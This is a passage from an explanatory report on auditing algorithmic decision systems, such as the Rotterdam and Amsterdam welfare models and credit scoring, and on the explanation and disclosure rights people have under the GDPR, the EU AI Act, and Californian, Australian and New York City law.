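Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. With *white-box* access, auditors can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. With *outside-the-box* access, they can also see information such as the training data, documentation, details of how people use the system, and the developer's own test results.

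Most of their evidence for white-box access comes from large neural networks, where auditors search for rare inputs that make a model fail. This evidence is less relevant to a credit model with 20 inputs, which an auditor can test quite thoroughly from outside. Their argument for outside-the-box access applies to both kinds of model, because an auditor cannot learn from any number of queries why the developers chose a target variable or what loan officers do with a score of 64.

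*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a later paper, is more favourable to queries. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it works with any type of model and provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves. It leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, since queries can be necessary but not sufficient.

Some auditors have data about people but can't query the model, so they train a copy of it. This takes a lot of data. In the parole simulation, Zaccour and colleagues estimated that an auditor would need about 2.6 times as many records to get reliable results this way.

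Partial access is sometimes enough to find serious faults. Sekara (2024) used a freedom of information request to get access to part of a Danish tool that helps caseworkers identify children at risk of maltreatment. Nobody had formally evaluated the tool. The audit found significant flaws in its method, including information leakage, which generally means that a model was trained on information that would not be available when making a real prediction.

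Interviews and questionnaires can uncover gaps in an organisation's procedures. Kanellopoulos examined the financial institution's system for sorting customers by digital literacy only by questioning the institution's experts, without using any of its data. Their answers showed that the institution had no formal process for dealing with customers the system had harmed or frustrated. An auditor who relies on this approach learns only what the staff know and are willing to admit.

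### Rotterdam: a model without its outcomes

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of having broken the rules. The model calculated each person's score from 315 inputs. On average, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year.

Once Lighthouse Reports had the model file, code and training data, its reporters ran two kinds of test. The first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. For the second, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in scores came from the gender entry. Paired tests like this also need fewer people than a comparison of separate groups, because they compare two scores for the same person.

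The two tests sometimes gave quite different results. Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child, the factor was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that are common among parents. Women's average scores were about 0.01 higher than men's in the real data but almost 0.02 higher in the copies, because other characteristics had partly hidden the effect of gender.

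Language had a larger effect. When the reporters set a person's Dutch proficiency to poor instead of good, that person was about 2.2 times as likely to get a high score. A profile combining several traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man's profile to be flagged.

Each kind of material led the reporters to different faults. The list of inputs showed that the model used caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on people's appearance. The training data included only 52 people under 27, although a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880, and age influenced the score more than any other input. Internal evaluations showed that the model was just 50 percent better at finding violations than random selection. The code contained a script for comparing groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

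The city withheld the results of its investigations from the reporters on privacy grounds. The reporters could show that the model gave women higher scores, but they couldn't check whether women had broken the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. The training data were also unrepresentative, because about half of the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The reporters' analysis is therefore strong evidence of how the model responded to particular traits, but weak evidence of how many people it wrongly flagged.

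The model was no longer in use by the time the reporters got the files. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city paused it in 2021 after external, government-backed auditors criticised it. The auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could lead to biased results.

### Amsterdam: outcomes from a live pilot

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed closer investigation, a choice that caseworkers normally made. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them and avoid bias. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include gender, nationality or age, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

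Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city handed over code and documents as soon as reporters asked. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests for the city to run on its own data, and the city sent back confusion matrices. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which auditors develop tests on imitation data and a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real data and model.

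The results for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing wrong among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag against one of them was more often a mistake. If the share of applications with real problems differs between groups, making one measure equal can make another less equal. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

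In the first test, the city applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the flagged ones, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed the weight of individual training cases. For example, among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality. When they tested the new model, most of the difference had disappeared.

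The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, the opposite of the original bias. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the project in November 2023.

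Lighthouse Reports could trace some of this to the threshold. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in the normal process. A threshold suited to the training data was therefore probably too low for real applicants, and the city could have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of men and 24.4 percent of women, an auditor would need about 1,400 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably, but the pilot had fewer than 1,600 in total. The auditor would need fewer people if wrongful flags were more common.

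The caseworkers had also shown a similar pattern when the city measured their performance earlier, wrongly flagging women and Dutch people more often. The cause might therefore be the applications, or how investigators decided that a flag was wrong, rather than the model. Having caseworkers screen the same applications in parallel would have helped find the cause, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced their screening during the pilot.

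The reversal appeared only with new applicants, so nobody could have discovered it from the model file. The confusion matrices revealed it, and also showed the reporters that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not examined. But the reporters had to trust the city's figures. The city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results differed from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of manipulation.

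An auditor who relied on public descriptions would have got a much better impression of the model. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. Yet the text, which the city last changed in September 2025, still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

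### Who audits, and who pays?

An organisation can audit itself, hire a firm, or let independent outsiders examine its system. Internal auditors have the best access and can act early. Amsterdam's own staff measured the bias before and during the pilot, and the city ended the project because of their results. But an internal team decides what to measure and publish.

Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Before the pilot, Amsterdam consulted several organisations, including Deloitte under a €35,000 contract, and all of them approved the project. The main opposition came from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. It objected on principle, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

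Auditors can also reach conclusions that embarrass the organisation that hired them. About two weeks after the news reports on student grants, the Dutch education minister announced two investigations, one by PwC for the minister and one by Algorithm Audit for DUO. Both confirmed the problem, and the government later apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. But the accusations were already public, the data came from the national statistics office, and Algorithm Audit published its analysis. A firm that audits a bank in private is under much less pressure to be strict.

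Casper and colleagues look for solutions in financial auditing, where auditors face the same conflict of interest. In the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on their independence, which government agencies enforce. AI audits had no widely adopted norms in January 2024, though some laws, such as New York City's on hiring software, require an independent auditor. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for a yearly audit by a firm that has not recently sold them other services related to what it audits.

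Journalists and academic researchers don't depend on the organisation for payment, but they often depend on it for information, as in Rotterdam. Companies can also pressure researchers. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that abandoned its study of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from the platform's owner, Meta.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to make such research less dependent on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can ask the company directly for data already public on the platform, such as posts and reaction counts.

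To get internal data, researchers have to apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks as defined in the Act, such as harm to fundamental rights, or the measures against those risks. The regulator decides, but the company can ask it to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

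The detailed rules on access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, so 2026 was the first full year in which researchers could use them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The usefulness of the internal data will depend on their quality. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Act asks platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless this would make the research impossible. In their simulations, leaving out unimportant inputs did little harm, but an auditor who queried a model without one important input could reach the wrong conclusion. A researcher may not know which inputs are important until she has seen them.

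Article 40 does not cover banks or welfare offices. To find out why a bank refuses one group more often than others, an outsider still needs the bank's consent, a court order or help from a regulator. Someone investigating a public body can also try a freedom of information request, as the reporters did in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

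## What can affected people do with what they are told?

People refused by a bank are in a better position than outside auditors because many laws give them a right to some account of their own case. They can use that account to learn that an algorithmic system was involved, correct wrong data, contest the decision, or change their situation to get a better result next time.

### Two versions of one letter

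In the invented car-loan case, the applicant scored 64 points and a loan officer then refused her because of two recent job changes. Suppose that one of those changes never happened. Her employer, Benton Logistics, renamed itself BLX Group, and the credit bureau recorded a new job. The bank could write to her like this:

> We cannot approve your application for a car loan. Principal reasons: length of residence; length of employment.

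It could also write this:

> We refused your application for a car loan on 5 March. Scoring software gave it 64 points. We approve applications with 70 points or more and refuse those below 60. A loan officer decides the rest, and refused yours because you changed jobs twice in the past year. We used an income of $30,000 and two years at your address, both from your form. Your credit file of 3 March lists three employers in the past year: Harlow Freight, Benton Logistics and BLX Group. If any of this is wrong, you can send us evidence and an officer will decide again. Even if it is all correct, you can give us your view and ask for a review by a second officer, who can overturn the decision. If your application had scored 70 points, we would have approved it without looking at your employment. An income of $36,000 or another year at your address would have been enough. We will keep these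 rules until the end of March next year.

| Use | Information she needs | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system was involved | That software scored her, and what the score was for | Missing | Included |
| Correcting wrong data | The values the bank used, and their sources | Missing | Included |
| Contesting the decision | The actual reason, and a reviewer who can change the result | A vague reason and no reviewer | Included |
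| Changing her situation | What would have changed the result, and how long that stays true | Two topics, with no targets | Included |

With the second letter, she would notice the mistake about her employer at once. The officer could hardly have noticed it, since the file showed two different company names.

People may need different facts to contest a decision than to improve their chances next time. If the bank had counted the applicant's age against her, she could not change her age, but she might have a strong legal complaint.

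British research suggests that people want most of what the second letter contains. In 2021 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had researchers ask members of the public what public bodies should disclose about their algorithms. The participants wanted to know what an algorithm was for, what data it used, how people oversaw it and whom to contact, as well as its risks and technical details. In citizens' juries held in 2019 by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, jurors cared more about accuracy than explanations when software diagnosed a stroke, but more about explanations when it screened job applicants. That seems reasonable, because a rejected candidate can contest the decision or prepare better for the next one, while a stroke patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right. Both groups were considering hypothetical cases and may not have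 known what they would need in a real dispute.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports all four uses to some extent. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it processes data about her and get a copy, so she can check it for mistakes. If the organisation makes a solely automated decision about her that has legal or similarly significant effects, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, she can give her point of view, contest the result and have a person intervene.

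Lawyers long disagreed about whether these articles give people a right to have a particular decision explained. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

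The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment of CK. The firm went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In 2019 a court ruled that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation. CK then sued the city.

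A second Austrian court asked an expert what the firm had to disclose to CK. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's answer. She had good reason to check it, because the firm had told her that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had received an assessment that led it to refuse her.

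The EU court ruled in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it showed her and the assessment behind the refusal. A general description of its methods was not enough, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse it from explaining.

The court also held that a firm can't meet this duty just by handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. This stops firms from overwhelming people with technical material. But it also makes it harder for someone with an expert's help to insist on the formula, although the Austrian court believed she needed the information on the expert's list to verify the firm's answer.

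According to the judgment, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it is particularly useful to someone who wants to do better next time. For someone who wants to contest the decision, its usefulness depends heavily on which changes the firm mentions. The expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet might have used. If the firm told CK that she would have passed at another address, that could be true but leave out that she would also have passed if she had been older. She would also need a copy of her data to check that the firm had the right address.

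A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must now give this material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exception. CK is therefore better placed than the Houston teachers, whose judge left the software company's trade secrets protected. But someone at the authority or court has to understand the formula and compare it with what the company told CK.

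The right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and having a person sign off at the end isn't enough to count as meaningful. In 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. If the car-loan bank were in the EU, the right would clearly cover an applicant it refused automatically at 55 points. It probably would not cover the applicant with 64 points, because a loan officer read her file and decided.

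### A proposal to narrow these rights

Both articles may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission has proposed. An organisation could more easily resist a request for personal data if the person wanted the data for something other than data protection, such as evidence for a dispute with an employer. At present, people can also argue that an automated decision was not necessary for a contract because a human could have decided just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough by itself.

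EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They next had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing articles remained in force.

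### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online version, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

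Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It covers systems that assess creditworthiness, so the applicant with 64 points could use it. The bank would have to tell her that her application went to an officer because of her score and that the officer objected to her job changes. A description of the software would leave out much of this. But Article 86 covers only AI, so a simple benefit program whose rules people wrote by hand would probably fall outside it, even if it had serious effects.

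AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that the new right in Article 86 may make little practical difference, because it applies only to high-risk systems and only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide the same right. This criticism is fair for fully automated decisions. But in many organisations, staff make the final decision, and Article 86 could matter a good deal to the people they refuse.

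BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, calls for explanations that help people recognise violations of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to the responsible authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. People would benefit from this, but the Act's article on explanations mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a bank could reasonably argue that its validation results are neither. BEUC is asking for guidelines that would settle such points.

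It is hard to say when Article 86 applies. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general date and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A bank asked for an explanation today could therefore argue that it doesn't yet use any high-risk system in the legal sense. Neither the list of postponed sections nor the recital explaining the delay mentions Article 86, so a court may have to decide.

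Some people may wait even longer for an explanation. The amended Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that kept an old scoring model unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

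People also need an authority to complain to. When the amendment was published, a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Credit notices and California's rules

In the United States, the rules on credit refusals are older and apply whether or not the lender uses software. The first letter might well satisfy them, because it gives one reason from the score and one from the officer's review. If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the bank to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. She could find the error about her employer that way, but only if she ordered the report and suspected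 that a renamed company was the problem.

California's rules come closer to the European ones. The state's privacy agency adopted them in 2025 and gave businesses that already use automated decision-making technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business has to notify people before it uses the technology on them. Afterwards, they can ask for the technology's purpose and logic, the output about them and how the business used that output. They can also opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

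These rules apply only when the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a decision by an officer who understands the score, reviews the file and can decide either way. California's privacy law also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including most of what a bank holds on a loan applicant. The rules will therefore matter more to job applicants and tenants than to borrowers. A business can also withhold trade secrets, and applicants have no equivalent of the confidential review that the EU court ordered.

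| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means; the right to one's own data is much broader | Her data, and the procedure and principles actually applied | The logic, if staff were meaningfully involved |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk AI | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly everything until December 2027 |
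| US credit notices | Credit refusals, with or without software | Principal reasons, and the credit file on request | Thresholds, and how the software took part |
| California's 2025 rules | Significant decisions with little or no human involvement | Purpose, logic, output and its use | Trade secrets, and most decisions by banks |

### Canadian visa applicants

All these rules assume that people can use the information they get. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents on a Canadian system for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. A government department had published a good deal about the system, but applicants still couldn't work out why they had been refused.

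The immigration department uses the system to sort applications by complexity. For some routine applications, the system also decides that the person is eligible, but an officer still checks whether there are other reasons to keep her out. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department says it doesn't show them the system's rules or its analysis of a case. This should keep officers from being swayed by the system, but it also means they can't explain to an applicant why the system classified her case as complex.

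The department had completed Canada's mandatory impact assessment, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Only nine of the risk questions call for a longer written answer. The assessment rates the overall impact as moderate, and the impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It describes bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but many of these documents are not public. In a separate review, Canada's National Research Council described the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can follow, and praised its transparency. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

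Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about immigration to Canada, written between June 2021 and September 2025. They used a program to group the posts by topic, then read the posts in three groups about visitor visas, around 5 percent of the total. The applicants hardly ever mentioned an algorithm. They asked how much money they needed in the bank, whether owning a house would help, and whether a US visa would speed things up.

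One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for his stay. An officer refused the visa because the friend's finances were insufficient to support the purpose of the trip. The refusal letter gave the legal provision and the reason, but not how much money would have been enough. The friend might have misunderstood the form, which he took to be asking only about the stopover, but the letter didn't help him find out whether he had.

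Other applicants tried to work out how long they would wait by comparing the department's published estimate with their own experience. In one discussion, the estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390. One applicant had waited 270 days. For a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth, the date of the decision mattered almost as much as the result. Das and colleagues argue that the official assessment overlooks this kind of harm. They also point out that if the software speeds up routine cases, people with complicated ones may benefit least.

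The study is good evidence that publishing documents about a system doesn't by itself help the people it affects, but much weaker evidence that the software treated anyone badly. Reddit users aren't representative of visa applicants, and nobody could tell from their posts how the software had sorted them. Even if the department had published the complete decision tree, the traveller with C$1,500 would have learned nothing about his refusal, because an officer made that decision. He needed to know why the officer refused him and how much money the officer expected him to have.

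Das and colleagues note that applicants who guess what officers want may misrepresent their circumstances to match it, so officers have to check more and everyone waits longer. The department might object that if it published the exact amount, people would borrow money for a few days to pass, but guessing already causes a similar problem. People with unusual cases also get less out of the forums, because few others have been in their position.

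### Drivers who went to court

Some workers have had more success using their rights than the visa applicants. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information about how its software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose certain personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

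In a related case, four drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that people had been involved in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

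These drivers' case depended on whether a person had really reviewed the result, and Uber had to prove that one had. An explanation of the fraud model could not have settled this question. The answer required facts about what the reviewers saw, what they were allowed to do, and whether they had asked the driver.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the Digital Omnibus would have affected these cases in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They applied the proposed amendments to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, and concluded that drivers would find it harder to get similar results. Companies could object that the drivers wanted their data for an employment dispute. In the fraud case, Uber could more easily argue that automated checks were necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if people could have done them.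 This is a legal argument by researchers at a trade union institute, and judges might read the new wording more narrowly. But the risk to access requests is plausible, because many workers want their data as evidence for a dispute.

### When one case is not enough

Critics object that individual rights place the work on the people who are least able to do it. A person has to know she has a right, write the request, understand the answer and perhaps go to court. CK had a final judgment in her favour by 2019, in a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. She was still trying to enforce it in 2025, when the EU court sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would keep going that long, and someone who has lost her job or her benefits has less money and time for it than most.

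The other objection is that many faults are invisible in a single case. In the audit example, the bank's loan officers approved half of the files they read from group A but only a quarter of those from group B. Suppose the applicant belongs to group B and everything in the second letter is true. She changed jobs twice, and the officer refused her for that reason. She still can't see that officers usually overlook job changes in applicants from group A, because even a good explanation of her own refusal won't include other people's results.

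If people pool what they have received, they can begin to see such patterns. With the formula for comparing two rates, an organisation that wants to detect a difference between 50 and 25 percent needs

n = 7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.5 − 0.25)² ≈ 55

files from each group. No single applicant has 55 files, but a union or a consumer organisation could collect them. It would have to be careful about who sends them in. People are more likely to come forward when the bank has refused them, so a collection of complaints would make the approval rates look too low, and perhaps more so in one group than the other. The organisation would need approved applicants as well.

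A representative body can also pay for lawyers and experts, and it doesn't have to start again with each member. A drivers' union supported the cases against Uber, and the Houston teachers' union was among those that sued the school district. The GDPR allows people to have a non-profit organisation complain or sue on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act on their own initiative. Since 27 July 2026, an amendment in the AI Act has also allowed consumer groups to sue over violations of the Act under the EU's rules on representative actions, which BEUC had asked for in 2022, but for most high-risk systems there will be little to sue over until the postponed rules apply.

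Workers on digital platforms should soon have the strongest collective rights. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires each platform to inform workers and their representatives about its automated systems. The representatives can have an expert help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one, within reason. A driver whose account the platform closes must receive written reasons and can ask for a review by a person. Her explanation and the union's information complement each other, because she knows what happened on the day in question and the union can find out whether it happened to others.

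Collective action doesn't help everyone. Visa applicants abroad have no union, and people refused loans have little else in common. Individual requests also remain necessary because, outside platform work, organisations that want to compare cases often depend on members who each ask for their own data. If the Digital Omnibus allows companies to reject requests made to gather evidence, these organisations could lose much of their evidence.

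## What do laws and public registers require, and is it enough?

People who request their own data learn about one case at a time, and only if they know they can ask. Some laws therefore require organisations to disclose information about their systems without being asked. The EU's AI Act requires the most information, but the public will see only a small part of it.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and law enforcement.

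Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation. It must explain what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, and how well the system performed in tests, including for particular groups. Documentation like this would have revealed that the American health-care model predicted spending instead of illness, but providers have to show it only to the authorities.

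A bank that buys a scoring system gets a shorter document, the instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose and accuracy, when it may fail, what input data it needs, and how staff should interpret its output and supervise it.

The system must also record events automatically, and both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most kinds of system, the Act doesn't list what a log must contain. The log would probably include the car-loan applicant's 64 points, but it might not include the loan officer's objection to her job changes. If the applicant complained after seven months, the log might already have been deleted, unless financial rules required the bank to keep it longer.

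Deployers have to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell those affected that they use it. Some must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, the people it may harm, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. It contains more context than anything else the Act requires, but a bank only has to send it to an authority, not publish it.

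Providers must register their high-risk systems in a public EU database, giving each system's purpose, a brief description of its data and logic, and usually its instructions for use. Public authorities must register the systems they use and summarise their impact assessments. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. Banks don't have to register as deployers, so someone investigating a refused loan could find the provider's entry, but not which banks use the system or what thresholds they apply.

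Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. The main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Models already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could buy an old one in 2029 and get none of the documents described above.

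The amendment kept a useful registration duty that the European Commission had wanted to abolish. A provider may decide that a system meant for one of the listed purposes is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system, though Cooley notes that the procedure is now simpler. Outsiders can then at least see that the provider has claimed an exemption and question it.

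### Australia's privacy policies

Australia's new rule covers more systems but requires much less information about each. It starts on 10 December 2026 and applies to government agencies, businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million and some other organisations. According to the *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation document from the privacy regulator, OAIC, these organisations must disclose their use of a computer program that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The duty applies only if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests and the program uses that person's personal information.

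The organisation then has to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the program uses, what kinds of decisions it makes alone, and what kinds it helps people make. An Australian bank could probably comply by writing, "We use income, employment history and credit reports in software that refuses some loan applications and helps our staff decide on others." Readers would learn that software was involved, which many loan applicants don't know, but they would learn nothing about its accuracy or the bank's thresholds.

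The rule does not depend on whether the software counts as AI. According to *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, law firm HopgoodGanim's account of the regulator's September 2026 guidance, the rule covers rule-based programs and even spreadsheets with automated formulas. It can also apply if a manager makes the final decision but relies heavily on the program's recommendation. Organisations generally don't have to disclose source code or trade secrets.

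Robodebt would therefore have fallen under this rule. But the department could have complied by stating that it used tax records and reported earnings to identify possible debts, without mentioning the averaging that produced the false debts.

The regulator wants privacy policies to present this information in a way that helps people challenge decisions, but the rule itself gives them no right to do so. Nor does it require organisations to notify the people affected or answer their questions. Since July 2026, Western Australia's own privacy law has required the organisations it covers to notify people, answer their questions, and let them challenge decisions and request human intervention.

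In October 2025, before the new rule, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, checked what 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions published under freedom of information law. Four (17 percent) disclosed that they used automation in decisions. Two more appeared to use it, according to other sources, but hadn't disclosed it. The reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 used it. The review shows that the public often couldn't find out whether an agency automated decisions. It doesn't show that most agencies were hiding something, because some of those 17 may never have used their authority.

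Enforcement may have become stricter. According to Neely (2026) in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, the regulator can now fine an organisation up to A$66,000 for omitting required content from its privacy policy, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. The regulator also checked the privacy policies of about 60 organisations in 2026, including pharmacies and car rental firms, and reported that a significant proportion did not comply. Those checks covered the older requirements, and the regulator has not published detailed results.

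### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the resulting statistics and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has enforced the law since July 2023 and can fine employers who break it.

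The main result of a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is

0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although using it may violate other laws against discrimination. The ratio doesn't show whether the software picked the right people, or what recruiters did with its recommendations. The figures need not come from the employer's own candidates, because the city's rules sometimes allow data pooled from several employers.

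Few employers publish the required information. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for it at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or concluded that the law didn't apply to them. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies.

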